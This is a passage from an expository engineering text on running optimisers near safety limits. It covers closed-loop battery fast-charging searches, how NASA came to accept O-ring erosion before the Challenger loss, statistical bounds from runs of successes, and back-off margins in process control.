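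0.2/C₁ + 0.2/C₂ + 0.2/C₃ + 0.2/C₄ = 1/6 hour

Here C₁ to C₄ are the C rates, and the first three determine the fourth. C₁ could be between 3.6 and 8, C₂ between 3.6 and 7, and C₃ between 3.6 and 5.6, while C₄ could not exceed 4.81. The upper limits fall as the cell charges, to keep it below 3.6 volts. A grid of values within these ranges gave 224 candidate protocols. All of them then topped up the cell at 1C until it reached 3.6 volts.

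Testing one cell to the end of its life took about 40 days. With 48 test channels, testing every protocol three times would have taken about 560 days. Attia and colleagues reduced this to 16 days by stopping each test after 100 cycles, which took four days, and predicting cycle life from the data collected up to that point. The predictor was a linear model trained on 41 cells from earlier tests. Its inputs included the cell's initial capacity and the change in its discharge voltage curve between cycles 10 and 100.

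For the next round, Bayesian optimisation selected the protocols with the highest upper confidence bounds on predicted lifetime. After four rounds and 185 usable cells, 117 of the 224 protocols remained untried.

Attia and colleagues then tested nine protocols on five cells each, running every cell to the end of its life. The table also shows how much heat each protocol would produce relative to a steady 4.8C charge if resistance were constant. The heat in each step is proportional to its current, because doubling the current quadruples the heating rate but halves the time.

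| Protocol (C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) | Extra heat | Life estimated by the search | Measured life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8, 5.2, 5.2, 4.16 | 1% | 1,185 cycles | 890 cycles |
| 5.2, 5.2, 4.8, 4.16 | 1% | 1,183 | 912 |
| 4.4, 5.6, 5.2, 4.25 | 1% | 1,174 | 884 |
| 3.6, 6.0, 5.6, 4.76 | 4% | 1,103 | 755 |
| 6.0, 5.6, 4.4, 3.83 | 3% | 954 | 880 |
| 7.0, 4.8, 4.8, 3.65 | 5% | 876 | 870 |
| 8.0, 4.4, 4.4, 3.94 | 8% | 818 | 702 |
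| 8.0, 6.0, 4.8, 3.00 | 14% | 775 | 584 |
| 8.0, 7.0, 5.2, 2.68 | 19% | 648 | 496 |

The first three rows are the search's winners. They averaged 895 cycles, compared with 728 for four protocols adapted from earlier publications.

### One cell under two objectives

All three winners lie inside the permitted range for every step. The fastest charge in Galuppini and colleagues' model starts at 8C and stays there for nearly two minutes, adding about a quarter of the cell's capacity. In Attia and colleagues' tests, the three protocols that started at 8C lasted only 594 cycles on average.

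The ten-minute requirement was still binding. Attia and colleagues note that cycle life falls dramatically with faster charging, so a search free to choose the charging time would probably have chosen a slower charge. The manufacturer designed these cells for a 17-minute fast charge, so charging them in ten minutes already used some of the margin in that design. With the charging time fixed, the problem resembles dividing a fixed total energy among CEBAF's cavities, where the best division can keep every cavity below its own limit.

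The two studies disagree on how fast the cell can charge. Real cells reached 80 per cent in ten minutes under a 3.6-volt cap, whereas the model's fastest charge with the same voltage and current limits took more than 13 minutes. The model probably reaches 3.6 volts too early. The order in which the model reaches its limits is therefore more useful for the comparison than its charging times.

Counting lifetime in the objective also covered damage that no limit described. Researchers usually recommend reducing the current as the cell fills, to avoid plating. Only ten of the 75 protocols with the highest estimated lives did so at every step or held the current level. Attia and colleagues suspect that heat was the main cause of wear, because it speeds up the growth of the film on the graphite. A nearly constant current produces the least heat for a given charging time. (Their printed rules also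 permit a steady 4.8C charge, which would produce the least heat of all, but it is missing from the list of 224.)

The protocol that started at 3.6C produces slightly less heat than the one that started at 7.0C but lasted 115 fewer cycles, so heat does not fully explain the differences in lifetime. Lithium plating may have contributed, because the 3.6C protocol charges faster towards the end, when the graphite is fuller.

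These results support the idea that an objective that includes damage can keep the optimum away from a limit without an added safety rule. The fuel cell studies could not test this because their objectives left out wear. In the battery experiment, people still chose the charging time, voltage cap and current ranges.

### How far the lifetime result can be trusted

The search ranked the nine protocols fairly well but exaggerated the differences between the best ones. It estimated that the top protocol would last 309 cycles longer than the one starting at 7.0C, but the measured difference was 20 cycles. With five cells per protocol, chance could easily explain the order of the protocols that lasted between 870 and 912 cycles. The evidence for a broad region of good settings inside the limits is much stronger than the evidence for any single best protocol.

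The predictor also overestimated the validated lifetimes by 145 cycles on average. Attia and colleagues attribute this to the cells' longer storage before testing. A later study of 224 ten-minute protocols, *Feature-driven closed-loop optimization for battery fast charging* (2023), optimises an early measurement closely related to cycle life instead of predicting cycle life itself. This removes the need to train a predictor, but the result still depends on early behaviour reflecting later wear.

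The tests used one type of cell from one production lot, in a chamber at 30 °C, where plating is relatively unlikely. In a cold car, a current that falls as the cell charges might well do better. Attia and colleagues expect the best protocol to change with temperature, chemistry and charging time. *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) notes that searches over predefined protocols may need repeating when the battery or the goal changes.

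Rare failures also barely affect average cycle life. Suppose a protocol gives 900 cycles, but one cell in 10,000 short-circuits and catches fire at cycle 100. The average falls only to 899.92. The experiment was also too small to detect such a risk. Even if none of the 185 cells had short-circuited, the true rate over 100 cycles could have been as high as 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even a low rate matters in electric cars, some of which contain thousands of cells. Whatever the objective, limits and protective electronics are still necessary to guard against such failures.

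### Optimising speed and ageing together

Attia and colleagues fixed the charging time because they considered any formula that combined speed and lifetime arbitrary. They suggested that businesses and consumers should help decide the balance. *Extending life of Lithium-ion battery systems by embracing heterogeneities* (2022) makes the choice explicit with a weight α that ranges from 0 for the least degradation to 1 for the fastest charge. *Optimal Charging Method for Effective Li-ion Battery Life Extension* (2020) instead lets users say how long they can wait and minimises ageing within that time, so a car parked overnight can charge gently.

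If the time limit is long enough, the best current may leave some margin before the deadline. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025), a 5-ampere-hour cell loses the least capacity per charge at about 3.5 amperes (0.7C), which is also the manufacturer's recommendation. Higher and lower currents both cause more loss. Charging at 3.5 amperes takes about 77 minutes, against a limit of 80, but the voltage limit is still active during the last part of the charge.

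*Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (2026) uses a reward that accounts for plating and the battery's state of health. It sets no strict limit on the plating overpotential, because some plating is unavoidable at fast-charging rates. The controller charges quickly while the battery is new and slows as it ages. With the usual method, charging time falls over the battery's life, presumably because a worn battery has less capacity to fill. Aged cells then spend more time at strongly negative overpotentials, so the same voltage limit protects them less than when they were new.

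*Expansion Force‐Based Adaptive Multistage Constant Current Fast Charging with Lithium Plating Detection*, another recent paper, uses the force of the cell's expansion to detect plating during charging and adapts the current in stages. If that signal proves reliable in ordinary battery packs, a charger could respond to plating itself instead of relying on a calculated overpotential.

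## The Challenger launches: how a limit gives way to past success

In the battery tests, as in the earlier cases, people set most of the limits in advance and the optimiser worked within them. People also revise limits over years of operation. NASA's space shuttle programme accepted more and more damage to a critical seal because each flight came back safely, although nobody proposed taking a larger risk.

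The shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It was the 25th shuttle flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to the destruction of the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster rocket.

### Two rubber rings in a rocket joint

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster as a stack of steel segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these field joints. The rings were 0.28 inches (7 millimetres) thick, according to findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push a layer of putty towards the primary ring, and the air trapped between them would press the ring into the gap between the metal parts. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring would seal the gap in the same way.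 Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a booster case at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The case was strong enough, but the joint, which should have closed under pressure, bent open by up to 0.052 inches and loosened the rings. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol did not believe the movement would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

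By 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983. Several managers still treated the secondary ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

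### How NASA accepted each finding

Recovery ships brought the boosters back after nearly every flight, so engineers could inspect the rings. They found erosion, where hot gas had burnt away part of a ring, and blow-by, where gas had passed a ring before it sealed.

| Flight | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (STS-2) | 0.053 inches burnt from a primary ring in a field joint | not reported at the top-level readiness review for the next flight |
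| February 1984 (41-B) | erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | accepted, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches removed had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 (51-C) | blow-by at field joints, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | accepted, because the exposure was short and there was a second ring |
| April 1985 (51-B) | a primary ring in a nozzle joint burnt to 0.171 inches without ever sealing, and its secondary ring burnt to 0.032 inches | a formal constraint on launches, which the booster manager then waived for each flight |

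The original design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. After the flight in February 1984, the working limit was 0.095 inches, only 5.6 per cent above the maximum erosion Thiokol had calculated. Fourteen months later, an O-ring eroded by nearly twice that maximum.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained this by saying that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one never had. Before each launch, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed gas. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hold the gas back and hide a faulty ring. NASA therefore raised the test pressure for nozzle joints to 200, which would blow through the putty and expose the fault.

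Raising the test pressure was a reasonable remedy for a real fault, but it made erosion more frequent. The test gas left holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them at ignition. Nozzle rings were damaged on 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56 per cent at 100 pounds per square inch and 88 per cent at 200. Both organisations knew that the test contributed to the erosion, and they accepted more of it to get a better check that the ring was in place.

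Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in a row. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure of the erosion problem, although his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

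The January 1985 flight had also been the coldest so far, with joints at 12 °C (53 °F). Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 38 °C the ring stayed in contact. At 24 °C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10 °C it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A ring in a booster has to seal within a fraction of a second.

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers warned against flying in the cold. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, recounts that company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. According to the Commission's data, the joint temperature at launch was −1 °C, 12 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

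That night the managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged field joints and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. They left out the flights without damage. Of the 23 flights whose boosters were inspected, all four at 17 °C or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the other 19, which were all at 19 °C or above. The boosters from one more warm flight sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was about 1 in 250.

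### Feynman's objection to the safety factor

After the January 1985 flight, officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of a ring's radius. In a laboratory test, a ring had not failed until technicians cut it a full radius deep. The officials called this a safety factor of three.

Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, argued in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that this misused the term "safety factor". Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of three design it to carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Likewise, the O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant the design had failed in a way nobody fully understood.

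The calculated maximum of 0.090 inches had a similar weakness. Thiokol had fitted a curve to scattered data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve. That scatter alone made erosion of 0.180 inches plausible, which is more than a ring's radius of 0.140 inches.

The margin Mulloy claimed in his testimony depended on which figures he compared. A ring with 0.125 inches removed had sealed in a test, and the deepest erosion seen in a field joint was 0.053 inches, so he put the margin at a factor of about two and a half. But the flight reviews had accepted erosion by comparing a predicted 0.090 inches with a tested 0.095. The reviews' comparison is the relevant one because it uses the worst damage expected rather than the worst seen so far, and a limit has to cover damage that hasn't happened yet.

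### What 24 successful launches can support

Suppose every launch has the same independent probability p of ending in a loss. The chance of n launches without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 launches the bound is 11.7 per cent, so a shuttle that lost more than one flight in nine could have produced the same record by luck. Another success would have lowered the bound only to 11.3 per cent. NASA would have needed 299 launches without a loss to bring it down to 1 per cent.

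Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The probability of 24 safe launches in a row is 79 per cent at the engineers' figure and almost 100 per cent at the managers'. Although the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, the record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

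In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate that the first flight had a risk of about 1 in 12, using a retrospective model that includes what NASA learned from its later accidents. If that risk had stayed constant, the chance of 24 safe launches would have been about 12 per cent, so the run of successes was lucky but not astonishing. They also estimate that the actual risk before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have predicted.

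The bound also depends on the launches being alike. Only four had joints at 17 °C or below, and four successes give an upper bound of 53 per cent. No shuttle had flown with joints near −1 °C, so the record gave no bound for those conditions.

Counting only losses also leaves out most of what the inspections found. Field joints showed signs of heat damage on seven of the 23 flights that engineers could inspect. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk is not tiny, near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights, and they did. T2 Laboratories also had near misses before its reactor exploded. Its 174 earlier batches were compatible with a risk of up to 1.7 per cent per batch.

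### Fine-tuning, normalisation of deviance and drift

In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) explain the accident as the result of fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals. Engineers add margin to make a system reliable, while managers have to control its cost and schedule, and come to see unused margin as waste. Each success makes failure seem less likely, so managers cut the margin a little more. Each cut makes success less likely, and the cuts continue until a serious failure occurs.

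This fits the final evening, when managers overruled engineers, better than it fits the preceding years. The joint never had a large margin for managers to reduce, since it had opened the wrong way in a test four years before the first flight. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, found that the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had also repeatedly advised NASA to accept the risk on earlier flights.

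Vaughan, a sociologist, published a detailed study of the launch decision in 1996, which she attributed to the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers responsible for the boosters first saw each anomaly as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, found a reason to accept it, and from then on treated that amount of damage as normal. The first acceptance mattered most because it became the precedent for the next. These acceptances changed the standard, so nobody had to overrule it.

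She describes why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. Several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one. The cold of January 1985 seemed unlikely to recur. Once erosion became common, the engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the joint. NASA's culture also required numerical evidence for launch decisions, so an engineer with only a strong suspicion found it hard to stop a launch.

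Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake by people who followed the rules, not misconduct. She writes that NASA managers abided by every launch decision rule, but this is open to dispute. The Commission found that Marshall had not reported its launch constraint to the next level of management, although NASA's procedures required it to. Some of the erosion was also not as expected, since the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Her account explains how people accepted the smaller anomalies better than it explains how they accepted that one.

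*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a more general model that doesn't need a run of successes. It represents an organisation's activities as a point moving in a space with three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push for the cheaper variations, and workers favour those that take less effort. Both pressures move the point towards the limit of acceptable performance.

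Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. Backup systems can make it harder to see, because the failure of one defence has no visible effect while another still works. When the primary ring in the damaged nozzle joint failed completely, the secondary ring held and the flight was a success. The December 1985 request to close old problems fits the pressure to reduce effort, since closure would have ended the flight-by-flight reviews. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) likewise attributes both Challenger and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 partly to the constraints under which NASA worked, for which it holds the White House and Congress partly responsible.

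The accounts differ mainly in what changes. For Starbuck and Milliken, it is people's estimate of the odds, and for Vaughan, it is the standard for what counts as normal. In Rasmussen's model, the way people work moves towards a boundary that may stay where it is. The accounts also suggest different remedies. Better statistics would correct an inflated estimate of the odds but would do little about a budget that rewards the cheapest way of working. An organisation can have all of these problems at once. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation in which pressure to improve performance also moves the accepted boundary.

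### When an optimiser follows the limit

None of these accounts deals with optimisation software, so applying them to it is an inference. People decide where a limit should be, and if the constraint is active, the optimiser moves the operating point to the new limit whenever they relax it. The next successes all happen at the new limit, and people can easily read them as proof that the old one was too strict.

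Suppose the managers of the reactor with a limit of 180 °C review that limit after every 24 runs and raise it by 5 °C if nothing has gone wrong. Nobody knows the risk that the vessel ruptures, but it is 0.1 per cent per run at 180 °C and triples with every 5 °C increase. The optimiser always chooses the highest permitted temperature.

| Limit and operating temperature | Income an hour | True risk per run | Chance that 24 runs are clean | Upper bound calculated from all clean runs so far |
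|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 360 | 0.1% | 98% | 11.7% |
| 185 °C | 370 | 0.3% | 93% | 6.1% |
| 190 °C | 380 | 0.9% | 80% | 4.1% |
| 195 °C | 390 | 2.7% | 52% | 3.1% |

At the first review, the managers see 24 clean runs at 180 °C and raise the limit to 185 °C. At the second, they have 48 clean runs, half of them at 185 °C. Their earlier decision appears to have been right, so they raise the limit again. At the third, they have 72 clean runs and raise it to 195 °C. The reactor reaches that temperature without a rupture in about 73 per cent of cases. By then the risk per run is 27 times what it was at the start, and the reactor has about a one in two chance of surviving the next 24 runs.

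The calculated bound in the last column falls at every step while the true risk rises, because the managers mistakenly combine runs at different temperatures as if they were alike. The 24 runs at each temperature, taken separately, never support a bound below 11.7 per cent. Clean runs are also weak evidence that a limit is too strict. At 190 °C, where the risk is nine times its original value, all 24 runs will usually still be clean.

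With human operators, the drift might be slower. An operator who likes to stay 10 degrees below the limit may well keep running at 170 °C after the managers raise the limit from 180 °C to 185 °C. The optimiser uses the extra 5 degrees at once. Its results can also include the constraint's multiplier, which shows that another degree would earn 2 units an hour. The managers get no comparable figure for the added risk at any review.

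The loop continues only if the objective is still rising at the limit. The version of the reactor with catalyst wear earns the most at 170 °C, so raising the limit would neither change the temperature nor produce clean runs at 185 °C to justify the next increase.

The shuttle differed from this example because nobody was trying to launch in the coldest weather allowed. The shuttle flew for nearly five years before a cold forecast and a tight schedule led to a launch near freezing. An optimiser whose objective improved with cold would have chosen the coldest permitted temperature on its next run. It would reach a badly placed limit sooner, leaving people less time to notice near misses.

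Warning limits set below the interlock can record those near misses, but they help only if people continue to treat each crossing as a warning. The shuttle's inspectors measured the O-ring erosion after each flight, and their measurements became part of the case for accepting it.

### Relaxing a limit after a test

Some limits are too strict, and keeping to them has drawbacks. The Greenwald limit on tokamak density produces many false alarms, and the DIII-D run with the strictest tearing threshold ended in a disruption.

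Rasmussen also doubts that a large margin is always safer. When engineers add margin, people tend to adapt by using it up, as some drivers do when better brakes let them drive faster. He argues that operating close to a known, visible boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin that will shrink unpredictably.

A direct test can show that a limit is safe to raise. Engineers could heat spare reactor vessels under pressure until they ruptured, to find the temperature at which they fail. Clean runs at 180 °C don't provide that information. If several vessels held until 230 °C, a new limit of 185 °C would leave a margin of 45 degrees below the measured point of failure. The 1977 water test on the booster case likewise went well beyond normal pressure, in a setting where nobody could get hurt.

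The Challenger case complicates this distinction, because NASA had test results as well as a run of successes. Rings with 0.095 and later 0.125 inches removed had sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in a booster. Those tests showed that a damaged ring could hold pressure, but not that a cold ring would follow a joint that was bending open. The springback tests of 1985 came much closer to testing that, and their results were a reason to tighten the limit on launch temperature. A test therefore has to include the conditions that make failure likely, and people have to act on the result even when it is unwelcome.

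Feynman describes a rule for the shuttle's main engines that NASA loosened without adequate tests. NASA had adopted the rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had each lasted twice as long without failing, and the FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. On test stands, engineers found cracks in the blades of a fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Under the rule, the limit would have been about 690 seconds, but NASA set the new limit at 1,375.

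At the power level then in use, NASA counted each second of running as half a second at full power. A flight ran the engines for about 500 seconds, so the new limit allowed five flights. A limit of half the time to the first crack would have allowed only two. The new limit was also less certain than it looked, because engineers had last seen those blades free of cracks at 1,100 seconds, and later tests found cracks at 1,150.

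NASA argued that a cracked blade could still run for some time before it broke, so inspections between flights would be enough. Feynman accepted that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and none had broken. The FAA was itself considering rules that would count the time a crack takes to grow, but only where engineers had analysed the growth with established models, stayed within known experience and thoroughly tested the materials. Feynman wrote that the shuttle engine met none of these conditions.

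Laboratories can reduce margin when they have better evidence. The chemists who ran the 2-butanol reactor cut their margin from 5 degrees to 1 once they could estimate the unreacted butanol from heat measurements during the batch, instead of relying on a guess about the process. They kept the limit itself at the boiling point.

The injection tuning at SuperKEKB separates the search from the limit in another way. Successful trials move the search region within a range that the operators fixed beforehand, but they never extend that range.

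## Holding the operating point back by tightening the limit

Like the chemists who ran the 2-butanol reactor, engineers in many industries keep a margin by giving the optimiser a stricter limit than the real one. They calculate the stricter limit from how much the process varies and how often they can accept a violation.

### From 180 to 173 °C

Suppose the reactor with the 180 °C limit has an imperfect temperature controller, so its true temperature is normally distributed around the setpoint, the value the operators ask for, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. At a setpoint of 180 °C, the reactor spends half its time above the limit.

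The managers decide that it may spend 1 per cent of its time there. A requirement of this kind, which caps the probability of a violation, is called a chance constraint:

P(T > 180) ≤ 0.01

A normally distributed value is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1 per cent of the time. The setpoint therefore has to be 2.33 × 3 = 7 °C below the limit, at 173 °C. This 7 °C gap is the back-off, and it loses 14 units an hour.

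| Permitted share of time above 180 °C | Back-off | Setpoint | Cost, units an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 °C | 175.1 °C | 10 |
| 1% | 7.0 °C | 173.0 °C | 14 |
| 0.1% | 9.3 °C | 170.7 °C | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 14.3 °C | 165.7 °C | 29 |

Reducing the allowed chance of exceeding the limit from 1 per cent to one in a million only doubles the loss in performance, because a normal distribution has thin tails. Real processes often have thicker tails, so the last row is the least reliable.

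Exceeding the limit 1 per cent of the time can also mean exceeding it on many days. If the temperature error were constant within each hour and independent from one hour to the next, the reactor would exceed the limit in at least one hour on 21 per cent of days. Reducing that to 1 per cent of days would require a back-off of about 10 degrees.

Choosing the percentage implicitly puts a price on violations. At 173 °C, backing off slightly further costs 2 units an hour per degree and cuts the time above the limit by about 0.9 percentage points per degree. This breaks even if an hour above the limit costs about 225 units, which is less than the reactor earns in an hour. If a violation could rupture the vessel, spending 1 per cent of the time above the limit is far too much. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) makes the price explicit for an antibody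 process whose best operating point lies at a quality limit. It recommends adapting the margin to minimise the combined cost of rejected product and of operating away from the optimum.

### Calculating back-off from disturbances and the controller

The simplest way to calculate the back-off is to assume the worst case. Govatsmark and Skogestad, in *Selection of Controlled Variables and Robust Setpoints*, give the example of a vessel whose maximum pressure is 10 bar and whose gauge may be wrong by 0.2 bar, so the operators have to aim for at most 9.8 bar. If the limit must hold at every moment, as a pressure limit must, the back-off also has to cover the controller's largest momentary error. A purity limit may apply only to the average, in which case brief deviations matter less. Govatsmark and Skogestad warn against counting an error twice, which happens if whoever set the limit had already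 allowed for it.

A statistical calculation needs the standard deviation of the limited quantity, which depends on the disturbances and on how quickly the controller corrects them. For a single temperature with random disturbances of strength s, and a controller that removes errors at a rate r,

σ² = s²/(2r)

A controller that works four times as fast therefore halves the standard deviation. In the reactor, σ would fall from 3 to 1.5 °C, and the back-off that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit at 1 per cent would fall from 7 to 3.5 °C.

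In *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014) use a multivariable version of this equation and choose the controller and the operating point together. They applied it to the evaporator that earns 693 dollars an hour with its product exactly at the minimum concentration of 35 per cent. They assumed variations of about 10 per cent in the feed and in the cooling water temperature, and set the back-off at two standard deviations for 95 per cent confidence.

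| | Target concentration | Profit, dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 35.00% | 693 |
| Disturbances, with the controller | 35.26% | 635 |
| Disturbances, no controller | 39.75% | −415 |

With the controller, a back-off of 0.26 percentage points costs 59 dollars an hour, or 8 per cent of the profit. Multiplying the back-off by the multiplier, 229 dollars an hour per point, gives nearly the same figure, about 60 dollars. Without the controller, the necessary back-off is 18 times as large and the plant loses money, though the size of this loss is a rough estimate because the profits come from an approximation around the optimum. The steam pressure is also at its limit, but it needs no back-off because the calculation assumes that operators can set it exactly.

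A controller can only reduce variation if it has room to act. Nabil and colleagues show this with a weight on a spring, which a motor should hold as close as possible to a height limit of 1 metre. Holding it exactly at the limit takes 12.8 newtons. The back-off is 0.36 metres with a motor that can deliver up to 15 newtons, and 0.17 metres with one that can deliver 18. The stronger motor has more spare force to counter disturbances, so it can hold the weight closer to the limit. The cautious tokamak controller had no such room when its beams were already at minimum power.

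When a process is too complicated for such equations, engineers use simulations to set the back-offs. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes a method for batch reactors that simulates many batches under random conditions and uses the spread of the results to set an initial back-off for each moment of the batch. It then scales all the back-offs up or down until the required share of simulated batches stays within the limits. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) describes a similar method for controllers based on neural networks. This method looks for the smallest back-offs that keep the process within its limits with the required probability, because larger ones reduce performance.

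### What plants do with better control

A better controller reduces the necessary back-off. Operators can then keep the old setpoint and have fewer violations, or move it closer to the limit and produce more. An article published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives the industry's slogan as "narrow the variance, shift the target".

Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, examine the methods that companies use to justify spending on control. A common one assumes that the improved plant will violate its limit exactly as often as before, so the average moves by

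(1 − new standard deviation/old standard deviation) × (limit − old average)

They compared the predictions with a real distillation column that concentrates ethanol to at least 74 per cent by weight. Operators had been adjusting the column's product flow by hand, and the improved system did it automatically.

| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average purity | 79.82% | 74.54% |
| Standard deviation | 2.495 points | 0.263 points |
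| Margin to the limit | 5.82 points | 0.54 points |
| Share of readings below the limit | 4.2% | 4.3% |

The variation fell by 89 per cent and the margin by 91 per cent. The column violated its limit as often as before, so the whole improvement went into recovering more ethanol.

The manual data also show that assuming a normal distribution can underestimate violations. The average purity was 2.33 standard deviations from the limit, the same distance as in the reactor at 173 °C, so a normal distribution would give violations 1 per cent of the time. They occurred about four times as often because the purity readings clustered around two values instead of one.

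That example involved a purity limit on one column, but engineers treat safety-related limits the same way. Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control* describes a furnace whose maximum temperature depends on what its tubes can withstand, and recommends better control as a way to run closer to that maximum. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports one vendor's figures of 3 to 5 per cent more throughput from advanced control. Surveys of how often plants keep some of the gain as margin are hard to find, and much of this literature comes from people who sell or install control systems.

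Safety can change even when the violation rate does not, because some faults are unrelated to the controller's normal variation. For example, if the reactor's thermometer starts reading 4 degrees too low, the controller will hold the true temperature 4 degrees above the setpoint.

| Standard deviation | Setpoint | Time above 180 °C, normal running | Time above 180 °C, faulty thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
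| 3 °C | 173 °C | 1% | 16% |
| 1.5 °C | 176.5 °C | 1% | 63% |
| 1.5 °C | 173 °C | under 0.001% | 2% |

In the second row, the operators take the whole gain as output and earn 7 more units an hour. Their violations in normal running are about half as large as before. However, the old back-off also partly covered the thermometer fault, and the new one covers much less of it.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article describes a similar danger with product specifications. A manufacturer of roofing shingles with a ten-year guarantee might rely on accelerated ageing tests to move its targets closer to the specification. If the tests miss something and the shingles fail after five years, the claims could bankrupt the company. According to the article, control specialists can say how much the variation will fall, but the people who run the plant decide how far to move the target.

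### Leaving room to vary the settings

An optimiser that learns by experiment also needs back-off because its own trials disturb the process. To find out which way to move, it has to change the settings slightly and measure the effect. At a limit, some of those changes cause a violation.

Bunin, in *Constraint Back-Offs for Safe, Sufficient Excitation*, calculates how much room the trials need. Let δ be the largest distance by which the experimenter wants to vary the settings, and let κ₁, κ₂ and so on be the steepest possible slopes of the constraint with respect to each setting. If the constraint at the current operating point satisfies g ≤ −b, with

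b = δ √(κ₁² + κ₂² + …)

then every trial within the distance δ respects the limit. The square root is the steepest slope that any combination of changes can produce. The safe search LoSBO uses the same kind of bound to limit each move, whereas Bunin works out how much margin to keep so that the experimenter can always move by δ.

The reactor with two settings, temperature and feed rate, has a cooling limit of T + 2F ≤ 240, with slopes of 1 for temperature and 2 for feed. If the operators want to vary the settings by a combined distance of 2, counting one degree and one litre a minute as equal, the cooling limit needs a back-off of 2 × √(1² + 2²), or about 4.5, and the temperature limit needs a back-off of 2 degrees. The best reference point then moves from 180 °C and 30 litres a minute to 178 °C and about 28.8. Leaving this room for experiments reduces income from 450 to 442 units an hour,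 a loss of nearly 2 per cent.

Bunin built a search on this rule and tested it on three simulated processes with two settings each: a chemical plant with a cap on a noxious product, a polystyrene reactor with a minimum molecular weight, and a continuous reactor with two constraints. The search raises and lowers each setting by 5 per cent of its range, estimates the slopes by fitting straight lines to the measurements, and adds an allowance for noise. It then moves to the best trial point that still has the required back-off, and repeats.

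With the back-off, the search violated no constraints in any of the three cases. When Bunin removed the back-off in the first case, the search still came near the optimum but violated the constraint repeatedly on the way. In the third case, the back-off and the noise allowance stopped the search noticeably short of the best production. He then reran all three cases, shrinking the changes and the measurement noise over time, and the search came very close to the optimum in each.

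A laboratory can choose to make smaller changes, but reducing the noise to a fifth by averaging would take about 25 repeated measurements per trial. The method also needs a starting point that is safe in every direction the search will first try, and its guarantee holds only if the estimated slopes are at least as steep as the real ones. Bunin says that how to estimate such slopes well is an open problem, and reports that an earlier program of his that used them still caused occasional violations.

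### The optimiser selects favourable errors

Back-off calculations usually assume that the model's error at the operating point is equally likely to be high or low. This assumption fails when an optimiser picked the setting because of the model's predictions, though it is reasonable for a setting that someone picked without looking at them.

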